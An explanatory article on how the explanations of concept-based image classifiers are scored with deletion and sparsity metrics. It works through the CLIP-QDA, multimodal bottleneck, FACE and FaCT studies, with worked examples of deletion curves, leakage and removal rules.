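# Scoring the explanations of concept-based models with deletion and sparsity metrics

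## What concept-based models are and what their explanations claim

Concept-based models are machine learning models, mostly image classifiers, that explain a prediction in terms of concepts, which are properties people have words for, such as "striped", "has wheels" or "pointy ears". Ordinary neural networks turn pixels into a label through a long series of intermediate numbers that have no agreed meaning. An older way of explaining them is the saliency map, a heatmap that highlights the image regions that mattered to the prediction. A bright patch over a cat's head doesn't show whether the ears, the fur or the whiskers affected the prediction. A concept explanation lists concepts such as pointy ears and whiskers, along with how much each one counted toward the prediction.

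Researchers who grade these explanations automatically often use two kinds of score. For a deletion score, they remove the named concepts one at a time and measure how quickly the prediction degrades. For a sparsity score, they count the concepts the explanation needs, and fewer is better. How useful either score is depends on what the explanation claims, which differs between two families of method.

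### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named one family of concept-based models and gave it its standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In a concept bottleneck model, a network g turns the image x into a list of scores, one for each named concept, and a second function f turns that list into a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The scores form a bottleneck because f never receives the image, so the image can influence the label only through them.

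Their bird classifier used a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. For g they adapted a large pretrained image network, and f was a single linear layer. When they trained both parts together, the model got the species wrong about 20% of the time, against 17.5% for a comparable network without concept training, and it got individual attributes wrong only about 3% of the time. For a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, f was a small three-layer network, so f is usually linear but doesn't have to be. Users can also overwrite a concept score and see whether the label changes. For example, a radiologist could check whether the model would still grade a case of arthritis as severe if the score for "joint space narrowing" were low.

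Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for training, which are expensive. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) avoided using them in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They had the language model GPT-3 list features for recognising each class, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to train a layer of concept scores on top of an existing network. Their version for ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with 1,000 classes, had 4,505 concepts and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original network.

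When f is linear, the explanation splits a class score into a contribution from each concept and a constant for the class, which add up exactly to the score. Oikarinen and colleagues compute each contribution by rescaling the concept's score to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, then multiplying it by the weight that links the concept to the class.

The reader sees the explanation as a bar chart. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the longest bar is labeled "a red head". Another is labeled "NOT a rosy breast". The score for "a rosy breast" is below average and its weight for this species is negative, so their product is positive and the missing rosy breast raises the score for red-headed woodpecker.

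### Concept extraction

The other family starts from a network already trained without concepts. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. A concept is a direction in that space. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped".

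That method requires the analyst to think of the concepts beforehand. Later methods search for directions automatically, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that they share a common form. Each approximates the activations A of many images by a product UVᵀ, where V holds the concept directions and U records how much of each concept each image contains. The methods differ in their constraints. K-means clustering assigns every image to exactly one concept, while non-negative matrix factorisation lets an image mix several concepts as long as no amount is negative. A further step estimates how important each direction is to the class. The approximation is rough. On the widely used network ResNet-50, the factorisation had an average relative error of 0.57 over ten ImageNet classes, where 0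 would be a perfect reconstruction. The concepts therefore omit much of the input to the network's final layers, which does not happen in a strict bottleneck.

The explanations also look different to the reader. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) applied non-negative factorisation to random crops of images. Their explanation of the class "chain saw" consists of groups of crops, a bar showing the importance of each group, and heatmaps that locate each concept in a given photograph. It contains no words until a person names the concepts. The researchers looked at the crops and tentatively named six. Two were parts of the saw, its engine and its blade; the others were tree trunks, greenery, and the heads and jeans of the people using it. In another example, a network had labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which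 is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway.

### Faithfulness, naming and usefulness

One can judge any such explanation on three separate criteria. Faithfulness is whether it matches what the model computes. Correct naming is whether its concepts have the right names, so that the score labelled "wing pattern" follows the pattern of the wing. Human usefulness is whether it helps a person do something, such as predict the model's next output or catch its mistakes.

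An explanation can be faithful to a model without matching what a person would point to. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a classifier that detects cows by the grass around them. An explanation that points to the grass is faithful, but it fails any test that compares it with a person's outline of the cow. Fel and colleagues warn in *CRAFT* that, conversely, concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses. Explanations can also be less useful than expected. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that saliency maps helped real users find biases in simple settings but did little for them in complex ones.

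A linear bottleneck's explanations are faithful to the step from concepts to label, because the contributions they report are the terms the model adds to compute the class score, but the step from image to concepts is opaque. Oikarinen and colleagues call the network up to the concept layer "mostly a black box", and the survey *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts concept bottleneck models as explainable without calling them inherently transparent. A long bar for "a red head" gives the exact effect of one number on the class score, but doesn't explain why the photograph produced that number.

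This opacity can hide a mismatch between a concept's name and what its score measures. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied saliency maps to the concept scores of bird models. For "wing pattern" the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg color" no saliency method picked out the leg. Saliency maps are imperfect evidence, but a plausible explanation is that Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attribute labels in training, so a network can predict the wing pattern correctly by recognising the species from any part of the body.

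Newer models have the same problem. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly detected a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, although the strongest evidence for them was on the lamp's stem and in the background. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) compared five bottleneck models trained on labelled concepts and found that the link between concepts and the right image regions was consistently weak, even where accuracy was high. A model that predicts 97% of its concepts correctly may therefore still rely on the wrong parts of the image.

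### Leakage

A related fault is leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concept names mean. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built an extreme example from images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5, then used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts for predicting whether a digit is odd or even. Since the true answer to both concepts is "no" for every remaining image, a classifier that knew only the concepts could do no better than guess, at 50% accuracy, but theirs reached 69%.

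The concept scores had even been learned first, without using the odd-or-even task. The extra information came from the scores being probabilities. An image close to the boundary of "is a 4" gets a higher score than one far away, so the two scores together roughly indicate where each digit lies relative to the others, and the second network used that information to predict odd or even.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage formally. C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, Y is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage towards the label occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). Leakage can also occur between concepts, when the representation of one concept reveals more about another than the true concept labels would.

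Rounding the scores to yes or no may not eliminate leakage, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data. Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that leakage should be eliminated entirely. Real concept lists have gaps, and a model whose list lacks "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless some other score carries the missing information. On this view, leakage is benign as long as the model still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts. This is a fair defence of the models as classifiers, but someone who takes the concept names on the bar chart at face value may still be misled.

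Leakage also limits what a deletion score can detect. In the digit example, the odd-or-even prediction depends on the score for "is a 4", so removing that score would disturb the prediction. A deletion test would therefore give a good score to an explanation that names a concept absent from every image.

### The deletion curve, worked through

Deletion scores came from work on pixel-level explanations. Petsiuk and colleagues blanked out an image's pixels in the order a saliency map ranked them, most important first, and plotted the probability of the predicted class after each deletion. They treated a sharp drop in probability, which gives a small area under the curve, as the sign of a good explanation.

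A deletion test on a concept-based model edits the concept scores instead of the pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues made one such edit by hand. Their ImageNet model had labelled an image of a strainer "poke bonnet", a type of hat, and when they changed the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, the label changed to "strainer". A deletion curve repeats this edit for each concept in the list in turn.

In an invented example, a linear bottleneck with five concepts scores a photograph of a cat. The contributions to the class "cat" are 2.0 for pointy ears, 1.2 for whiskers, 0.5 for fur, 0.2 for a long tail and 0.1 for a sofa in the background. The class constant is zero, so the class score is 4.0. Deleting a concept here means setting its contribution to zero, though other removal rules can give different results. Deleting the concepts from largest to smallest contribution lowers the score from 4.0 to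 2.0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and finally 0.

The area under the straight lines joining these six points is 2.0 + 2.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 5.2, with the first and last points counting half. Dividing this by the number of steps, 5, and the starting score, 4.0, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives 5.2 ÷ (5 × 4.0) = 0.26.

| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | 5 removed | Normalised area |
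|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Smallest first | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Random, on average | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |

The random order averages 0.50 because each concept is equally likely to be removed at each step, so the average curve falls in a straight line. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) had already used the idea of reversing the order. It removed image regions in both directions and measured quality by the gap between the two curves. For the cat, the gap is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

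Small mistakes in an explanation's ranking raise the area only slightly. Swapping the tail and the sofa raises it from 0.26 to 0.265, and swapping the ears and the whiskers raises it to 0.30.

Removing the largest contribution first always lowers the curve fastest, so no order of these five concepts can score better than 0.26. An explanation that ranks concepts by their contributions in a linear model therefore gets the best possible score automatically, even if the "pointy ears" concept has nothing to do with ears.

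The area also depends on how unequal the contributions are. If the five concepts contributed 0.8 each, the class score would still be 4.0 and the explanation would be just as exact, but the area would be 0.50 in every deletion order. Alshami and colleagues use this dependence deliberately. They rank concepts by their effect on the score of the true class, remove them in that order and track the model's performance. They interpret a quick fall as a sign that predictions depend on a compact set of concepts. Compactness is reasonable to measure, but it is a property of the model, so a difference between two models' deletion scores may have little to do with which one has the more faithful explanation.

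### Why people want few concepts

Sparsity, in its plain sense, is how few concepts an explanation uses. It is useful because a chart with 4,505 bars is too long to read. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, cite earlier research by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which users preferred explanations with only a handful of concepts.

Model builders can enforce this during training. Oikarinen and colleagues penalised the weights of the final layer until only 25 to 35 per class were nonzero, which they judged few enough to keep the decisions interpretable. When they applied the same restriction to ordinary networks without concepts, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.4% on ImageNet, and from 48.6% to 38.5% on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

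In the cat example, the ears and whiskers alone contribute 3.2 of the 4.0 points, and most readers wouldn't need the sofa in the explanation. Whether the explanation uses two concepts or five depends on the cutoff for counting a concept, and researchers use several incompatible formulas for this.

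## The CLIP-QDA study, which scored explanations by removing concepts

In a linear bottleneck, ranking concepts by contribution automatically gives the best possible deletion score, so a deletion test reveals little. In *CLIP-QDA*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023) ran a deletion test on a bottleneck whose class scores don't split into one contribution per concept. Explanation methods can rank the same concepts differently in such a model, and a deletion score gives some evidence about which ranking is better.

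### A classifier built from CLIP scores

CLIP scores the image against each phrase in a list of concepts, which represents the image as a list of numbers z, one per concept.

The classifier treats the scores of each class as a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, in as many dimensions as there are concepts. Class c has a mean μ_c, which holds the average score of every concept for that class, and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much the scores vary and which ones rise and fall together. With π_c for the share of training images in class c, the class score is

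log π_c − ½ log|Σ_c| − ½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the class with the highest score wins. Statisticians call this method quadratic discriminant analysis, hence "QDA". The classifier needs nothing from the training data except these means, covariances and class shares.

The last term multiplies concept scores by each other. How much "whiskers" counts toward "cat" can therefore depend on the score for "fur", and there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit between them. CLIP-SHAP applies SHAP, a general-purpose method, to the concept scores. It measures how the output changes when a concept is added to different combinations of the others, then averages those changes. CLIP-LIME applies LIME, another general-purpose method, which varies the concept scores around the image's own and fits a linear function to the resulting outputs. The study compared these with other explanations,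 including two from previously published bottleneck models, and with a random ranking.

### From a ranking to a score

The deletion test starts from an explanation's ranking of the concepts. The researchers set the top concept's score to its average value and run the classifier again. They repeat this with the top two concepts, the top three and so on, up to nine, and record the accuracy at each stage. The deletion score is the normalised area under the accuracy curve, and lower is better.

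Accuracy is a coarser measure than the class score in the cat example. It changes only when a prediction changes from right to wrong or back, so an image that the model classifies by a wide margin can lose several important concepts without affecting the curve.

The limit of nine deletions restricts the test to the top of each ranking, which is the part a reader is likely to see. Two explanations that agree on the first nine concepts but disagree on the rest get the same score. Nine deletions remove more than half of a 17-concept list but only about a ninth of an 80-concept list, so random deletion should usually do more damage with the shorter list.

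The formula printed in the paper doesn't match the reported numbers. It adds up as many as nine accuracies without dividing by their number. With three equally common classes, a classifier that guessed at every stage would be right about a third of the time, so its nine accuracies would add up to about 3. The reported values are fractions such as 0.48, which make sense only as averages, so a deletion score of 0.48 would mean that accuracy averaged 48% over the deletions.

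Replacing a concept's score with its average is often not neutral in a Gaussian classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pointy ears" has a mean score of 0.27 for cats, 0.23 for dogs and 0.16 for cars, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each class. If the classes are equally large, the overall average is 0.22. A photograph of a cat scores 0.29, which is about 55 times as likely for a cat as for a dog. After deletion the score is 0.22, which is about 20 times as likely for a dog as for a cat, so the deletion has replaced evidence for "cat" with evidence for "dog".

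A neutral alternative for this classifier is to drop the concept's entry from every mean and its row and column from every covariance matrix, which gives exactly the classifier one would have built without the concept. In a linear bottleneck with standardised scores, however, the average is neutral because it makes the concept's contribution zero. The same removal rule can therefore be harsher on one model than on another.

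*Back to the Baseline* (2025) ran pixel-deletion tests of more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement value, such as zero, the mean or noise. Deletion tests on concepts extracted from trained networks also require choosing a replacement value.

### What the scores were

On Cats/Dogs/Cars, a dataset with those three classes, CLIP-SHAP scored 0.48 with one set of concepts and 0.38 with another, while random rankings scored 0.83 and 0.75. Deleting the concepts CLIP-SHAP ranked highest therefore lowered accuracy by an average of 35 to 37 percentage points more than deleting concepts at random.

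The random row makes these numbers much easier to interpret. A score of 0.48 could come from a good ranking, or from a fragile classifier that fails whichever concepts one removes. The random row's 0.83 is evidence against fragility, at least if it comes from the same classifier. *Found in Translation* (2025) uses the same kind of control for face verification. It covers up facial concepts in order of importance and then in random order, and treats the random order as the lower bound that an explanation should beat.

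On the second concept set, one of the published methods was no better at finding influential concepts than a random ranking. It is hard to tell which concepts that set contained, because the paper's text and table captions disagree about which set is Set 1 and which is Set 2. Methods can still be compared within a column, but one can't safely conclude which kind of concept list makes explanations better.

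On PASCAL-Part, a dataset of photographs with labelled object parts, the explanation method with the best deletion score depended on the concept set. Someone using this study to choose a method would have to repeat the test with their own concepts.

The study's second measure, the detection score, is the overlap between an explanation's top concepts and a list of concepts expected for the class. For a cat, including whiskers among the top concepts raises the score, while including a sofa lowers it. Going by the concept lists, random rankings should score about 10 in 80 (0.125) in one case and 2 in 17 (0.118) in the other, and their actual scores were close to that.

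CLIP-LIME's detection score on PASCAL-Part was below random. Its linear approximation could be ranking concepts badly, or the classifier could be relying on concepts missing from the list, in which case CLIP-LIME would be right to name them. The detection score can't distinguish these cases, as with the cow detector that relied on grass.

Unlike deletion, detection at least depends on the concepts' names. Kazmierczak and colleagues also used a concept set made of random words, and later research suggests that a bottleneck can classify well even when its concepts mean less than random words do. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the concepts with random directions in the network's activation space. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, approached that of a network with no bottleneck.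 Bottlenecks built from common sources of concepts performed about as well as random ones of the same size. Kazmierczak and colleagues later asked people to rate explanations directly.

### Comparing explanations of different models

Some rows in the CLIP-QDA tables report scores for explanations of different classifiers. LaBo (a published bottleneck model) and another published method have their own classifiers, and the paper doesn't specify which classifier the random row used. A low score in such a table may come from a good ranking, a classifier that depends on very few concepts, or a classifier that was less accurate to begin with.

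*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) raises a related objection to deletion tests on pixels. The score depends directly on the model's output, so it can change when only the model's calibration changes, meaning how confident the model is for a given level of accuracy. CLIP-QDA mostly avoids this problem by tracking accuracy, because a model can become less confident in every prediction without changing any label. Tracking accuracy doesn't remove differences in starting accuracy or in how the model spreads its evidence.

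Alshami and colleagues show how large those differences can be. They ran their deletion test, which sets removed concepts to zero and tracks accuracy, on six bottleneck models trained on labelled concepts. They used the same ranking and removal rules throughout, so only the models differed. The table gives their results on the bird photographs and on PartImageNet, a dataset with 158 classes but only 40 concepts.

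| Model | Accuracy, birds | Deletion area, birds | Accuracy, PartImageNet | Deletion area, PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 70% | 0.097 | 71% | 0.062 |
| CEM | 73% | 0.465 | 75% | 0.502 |
| MCBM | 74% | 0.114 | 72% | 0.089 |
| AR-CBM | 72% | 0.088 | 9% | 0.010 |
| SCBM-G | 73% | 0.074 | 10% | 0.008 |
| SCBM-A | 73% | 0.071 | 10% | 0.010 |

On the birds, all six models had similar accuracy, yet the deletion area ranged from 0.071 to 0.465. The outlier is CEM, which represents each concept by 16 numbers instead of one. Alshami and colleagues interpret its slow decline as a sign that it spreads evidence widely across concepts. An explanation of SCBM-A would appear far better than an explanation of CEM, even though the same rule had produced both rankings.

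On PartImageNet, the three lowest areas belong to models with a starting accuracy of only 9% or 10%, so their curves could fall very little. Dividing each area by the model's starting accuracy changes the order. AR-CBM goes from 0.010 to 0.11 and the standard bottleneck from 0.062 to 0.09, so the standard bottleneck now has the lower score.

The standard bottleneck's low deletion area is a good score, but it doesn't show that the model's concepts are sound. A classifier given the true yes-or-no concept labels reached only about 12% accuracy on PartImageNet, because 40 shared parts don't distinguish 158 classes. The standard bottleneck reached 71% with the same concepts, so most of its accuracy must come from leakage.

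A fairer comparison would hold the classifier fixed and change only the ranking of concepts. If that is impossible because an explanation is part of its model, each model needs its own random-ranking baseline and starting accuracy. One could then compare how much each explanation improves on a random ranking for the same model, though larger improvements would still be possible on models whose evidence is concentrated in a few concepts.

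### Keeping only the top concepts, then removing them

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this confusion by testing one classifier against random selections from its own active concepts. The paper's model is also built on CLIP but has two concept layers, one that scores the image on each concept and one that scores the class name on the same concepts. There are 4,751 concepts for ImageNet and 370 for the bird dataset. The model sets negative scores to zero and, for each concept, multiplies the image's score by the class's score. It then adds the five largest products and rescales the sum to get the class score. Each rescaled product is that concept's contribution.

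The researchers ranked the concepts by contribution and ran two tests. In the keep-only test, which they call sufficiency, they kept only the top k concepts before classifying the image. In the remove-only test, which they call comprehensiveness, they removed only the top k. They repeated both tests with k concepts chosen at random from those with a positive contribution. A good explanation should give higher accuracy than the random selections in the keep-only test and lower accuracy in the remove-only test.

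The tests used the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images and a set of 5,790 bird photographs. The intact model classified 81.74% of the ImageNet images and 76.46% of the bird photographs correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | k | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 47.44 | 18.34 | 59.91 | 74.51 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 70.73 | 36.15 | 31.62 | 62.48 |
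| ImageNet | 3 | 79.16 | 54.91 | 12.87 | 47.80 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 81.72 | 76.42 | 3.86 | 22.08 |
| Birds | 1 | 40.36 | 19.21 | 43.16 | 58.79 |
| Birds | 2 | 62.28 | 38.91 | 20.90 | 41.19 |
| Birds | 3 | 72.59 | 57.24 | 7.58 | 27.24 |
| Birds | 5 | 76.46 | 75.04 | 2.02 | 8.51 |

On ImageNet, keeping only three well-chosen concepts out of 4,751 left accuracy within three points of the intact model's, and removing those three cut it to 12.87%. Three random concepts preserved much less accuracy when kept and reduced it much less when removed.

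The two tests can disagree, which is a good reason to run both. Suppose a model can recognise a cat from either its pointy ears or its whiskers. Removing the ears doesn't change the prediction, because the whiskers are still there, so a removal test would make the ears look unimportant. Keeping only the ears would show that they can support the prediction alone.

Shi and colleagues call their random selections relatively strong controls. Only about ten candidate concepts influence a typical prediction, so a random choice among them often includes important ones. With exactly ten candidates, three random picks would include at least one of the top three about 71% of the time. If the researchers had drawn from all 4,751 concepts instead, the random picks would seldom have included any that influenced the prediction. Removing them would have had almost no effect, and even a mediocre ranking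 would have looked good by comparison.

The small number of candidates also explains why the gap narrows at k = 5. Five randomly selected concepts kept 76.42% accuracy on ImageNet, about five points less than the top five. An explanation's advantage over chance therefore depends on how many concepts the researchers select. An average over a whole curve, such as CLIP-QDA's, doesn't show where on the curve that advantage occurs.

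The keep-only result at k = 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the class score never includes more than five products. Keeping the five that produced the winning score leaves that score intact, while rival classes can only lose products, so the label can't change except through rescaling. Accuracy was unchanged on the birds and almost unchanged on ImageNet, and the researchers take the bird result to suggest that the selected concepts capture most of the evidence behind the decision. The results for one, two and three concepts are more informative.

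Even there, the test doesn't compare competing explanations of the model. As in a linear bottleneck, the ranking is bound to do well, and its margin over random selection mostly reflects how unequal the contributions are. The tables give good evidence that this model relies on few concepts for each image, but they can't show whether a concept called "leopard" responds to leopards.

The researchers used a different random control to test whether it mattered which concepts were raised. They first took the concepts that an object detector had found in each image and moderately raised their scores. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on the bird images. They then shuffled which concept each detection referred to, keeping the number of raised scores per image the same. After the shuffle, accuracy was 81.08% on ImageNet and only 53.54% on the bird images, so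 the gain depended on raising the right concepts.

However, for training images, the researchers asked the detector only about concepts listed for the image's correct class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, raising the detected concepts also gave the model a hint about the answer, and shuffling the names removed that hint along with the meaning. In a smaller check without this problem, the researchers showed GPT-4o, which can interpret images, groups of bird photographs without their class labels and asked whether each group matched a concept's name. For 60 randomly chosen concepts, the highest-scoring photographs matched 66.67% of the time, compared with 30.83% for random photographs. The names therefore carry real information, but for a third of the concepts even the highest-scoring photographs didn't fit the name.

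## Concept deletion inside trained networks, and how the removal rule picks the winner

A bottleneck model computes its label from concept scores, so deleting a concept means editing its score. An ordinary trained network has no concept scores, so researchers have to extract concepts from its activations first, then turn each deletion back into activations that the rest of the network can process. Both steps can affect the deletion score.

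### Deleting an extracted concept

CRAFT and its successors usually work at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They approximate the activations of images from one class as UVᵀ, with the concept amounts in U and the concept directions in V. To delete a concept, they set its amounts in U to zero, multiply by Vᵀ to rebuild the activations, and pass them through the final layer to get the class scores.

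Suppose the layer has three activations. The direction for "pointy ears" is (2, 0, 1) and the direction for "whiskers" is (0, 1, 1). A photograph of a cat has a value of 1.0 for ears and 0.8 for whiskers, so its rebuilt activations are (2.0, 0.8, 1.8). If the final layer's weights for "cat" are (0.5, 0.5, 1), the class score is 3.2. Setting the ears value to zero leaves activations of (0, 0.8, 0.8) and a score of 1.2, so the ears contributed 2.0, as in the earlier cat example.

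The network's real activations for the photograph might be (2.2, 0.5, 1.9). No mixture of ears and whiskers gives exactly those numbers, so rebuilding the activations from these concepts discards the difference. Every deletion therefore starts from an approximation of the network's real activations.

The order of deletion comes from a separate estimate of importance. CRAFT uses Sobol indices. It varies the amounts of all the concepts at random and calculates how much of the variation in the class score is due to each one. Fel, Picard and colleagues found that this identified important concepts better than the sensitivity scores used in earlier research with directions such as "striped".

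### FACE, where a higher score is better

A factorisation can reproduce the activations closely and still change the prediction, because a small error in the wrong direction may change a class score a lot. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens by taking images that the network ResNet-34 had classified correctly, rebuilding their activations from extracted concepts and rerunning the final layer. For the class "train", only 40% of the images kept the right label with concepts from CRAFT.

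Their own method, FACE, looks for concepts that minimise

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UVᵀ))

where A is the real activations and h is the part of the network after them. The first term is the error in the activations. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the rebuild shifts the predicted class probabilities, and λ sets how much that shift counts. Activations rebuilt from FACE's concepts kept every label in the check.

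Bhusal and colleagues then ran a deletion test with 25 concepts per class. They set concepts to zero in order of importance, recorded the accuracy after each deletion and computed

1/(r + 1) × Σ (accuracy₀ − accuracyₖ), summed over k = 1 to r

where r is the number of concepts. This adds up the accuracy lost, so a higher score is better. Kazmierczak and colleagues and Alshami and colleagues averaged the accuracy that remained, so a lower score was better in their tables. A reader who carries one convention over to the other will rank the methods backwards.

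The table compares FACE with CRAFT, ICE and ACE. ICE also factorises activations, while ACE cuts images into segments and clusters them. The test images came from ten ImageNet classes, five COCO classes (photographs of everyday scenes) and four CelebA classes (celebrity faces, sorted here by hair colour or the presence of a hat).

| Method | ResNet-34, ImageNet | ResNet-34, COCO | ResNet-34, CelebA | MobileNetV2, ImageNet |
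|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.510 | 0.577 | – | – |
| ICE | 0.484 | 0.632 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.691 | 0.604 | 0.646 |
| FACE | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.635 | 0.882 |

If accuracy starts at 100%, a score of 0.891 means accuracy averaged about 7% over the 25 deletions, and CRAFT's score of 0.752 means it averaged about 22%.

However, accuracy doesn't always start at 100%. The formula appears to take accuracy₀ from the rebuilt activations, before any deletion. If a rebuild keeps only 40% of labels, deletions can lower accuracy by at most 40 points, and the score can't exceed about 0.38 however good the ranking is. A poor rebuild therefore hurts a method on this scale, but it would help on a scale where lower is better, because accuracy was low from the start.

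The low CelebA scores may simply reflect the small number of classes, which is also how Bhusal and colleagues explain them. Once all 25 concepts are set to zero, the activations are zero too, and the final layer gives every image the same label. With four classes, that label is right for one class in four, which limits the average drop.

A larger difficulty is that each method deletes its own concepts. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept is the head and FACE's is the fur on the body. For people with grey hair, CRAFT highlights the hair, ICE the forehead and FACE the facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. The deletion scores are weak support for that, since a method can also score well by concentrating most of the importance in a few concepts. By their own sparsity measure, FACE does this more than the other methods.

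It is also unclear how much of FACE's lead comes from the added penalty. When the researchers varied the penalty's weight, λ, on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 at every setting from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and higher at all stronger ones. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is practically no penalty, so these figures give no sign that a weight of 10⁻⁵ had any effect, although the paper's plots show deletion scores improving there. The factorisation's starting values had a large effect. For the class "golf", replacing random values with a structured first approximation raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92, a bigger change than the gap between FACE and CRAFT in any column of the table.

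### Why contribution rankings win at the last layer

Comparing only the rankings of a fixed set of concepts would avoid these problems, but there is little to compare at the penultimate layer. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that the importance methods gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible order for concept deletion there.

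In the cat example, the final layer is linear, so each concept has a fixed weight, 2.0 for ears and 1.5 for whiskers. The gradient for ears is how fast the class score changes as the amount of ears changes, which is just the weight. Multiplying it by the amount, 1.0, gives a contribution of 2.0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from zero to the actual amounts, and because the gradient is constant along the path, the result is also 2.0. Occlusion removes the ears and records the drop in the class score from 3.2 to 1.2, which is again 2.0. RISE averages the class score over random selections that include the ears, and a concept with a larger contribution always has a higher average.

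All four therefore sort the concepts by contribution, which gives the best possible score here for the same reason as in a linear bottleneck.

Methods outside this group can lose for equally simple reasons. Saliency, here meaning the gradient alone, ignores how much of a concept is present. It would rank a concept with a weight of 3.0 above ears and whiskers even in a photograph without that concept, where deleting it changes nothing. Sobol indices ignore the sign of a contribution. When the score is a sum of contributions, the indices are proportional to the square of each one, so a concept that contributes −1.5 ranks above whiskers at 1.2, even though deleting the negative concept raises the score for "cat".

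The proof applies to the class score, but FACE's test measures accuracy, which depends on the differences between class scores. If the ears add 2.0 to "cat" and 1.9 to "fox", deleting them changes the gap between the two classes by only 0.1, so ranking concepts by their contribution to "cat" may no longer be the best choice.

### FaCT, which tests deeper layers

The part of the network before the last layer is not a simple sum. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that still splits each class score exactly. The model is based on B-cos networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input and adds no constants. For a single image, the whole network is therefore equivalent to one matrix multiplication.

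A sparse autoencoder, a small network inserted into a chosen layer, rebuilds that layer's activations from a long list of concepts, only a few of which are active at once. The later layers receive only the rebuilt activations, so everything they use passes through the concepts. Inserting the autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three points. The class score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, even when the concepts come from an early layer. In one photograph of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the class score.

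The sum is exact only for the intact image. Because the matrices depend on the input, deleting one concept changes the weights of the others, so ranking by contribution may not give the best deletion curve. A deletion test can therefore be informative here, unlike at the last layer.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted the same concepts in different orders, on eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They argue that the concept set must stay fixed, since differences in the number of concepts, or in how importance is spread among them, would otherwise distort the result. FACE's comparison does not keep it fixed. Deleting concepts in order of contribution made class score and accuracy fall faster than ordering them by Saliency or Sobol indices, especially in early layers.

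The Sobol ranking was at a disadvantage because the model has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, compared with 25 for each class in FACE, and the researchers had enough compute for only 4 sampling designs instead of CRAFT's 32. Even with 4, each image needed more than 32,000 runs of the network. Part of the gap could therefore reflect a rough estimate of the Sobol indices.

In early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The researchers traced this to a handful of concepts that are active in every image, which they suspect store the average activation. When they protected these concepts from deletion, the collapse disappeared, but the contribution ranking still beat the others.

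### How the removal rule changes the order

A concept that is always active looks vital when deletion sets it to zero, because no real image has a value of zero for that concept. Replacing it with its average might change the output very little. For example, if ears are common in the images used to compute the average and visible whiskers are rare, replacing the cat's ears with their average could change the output much less than setting them to zero, while the two replacements could have similar effects for its whiskers.

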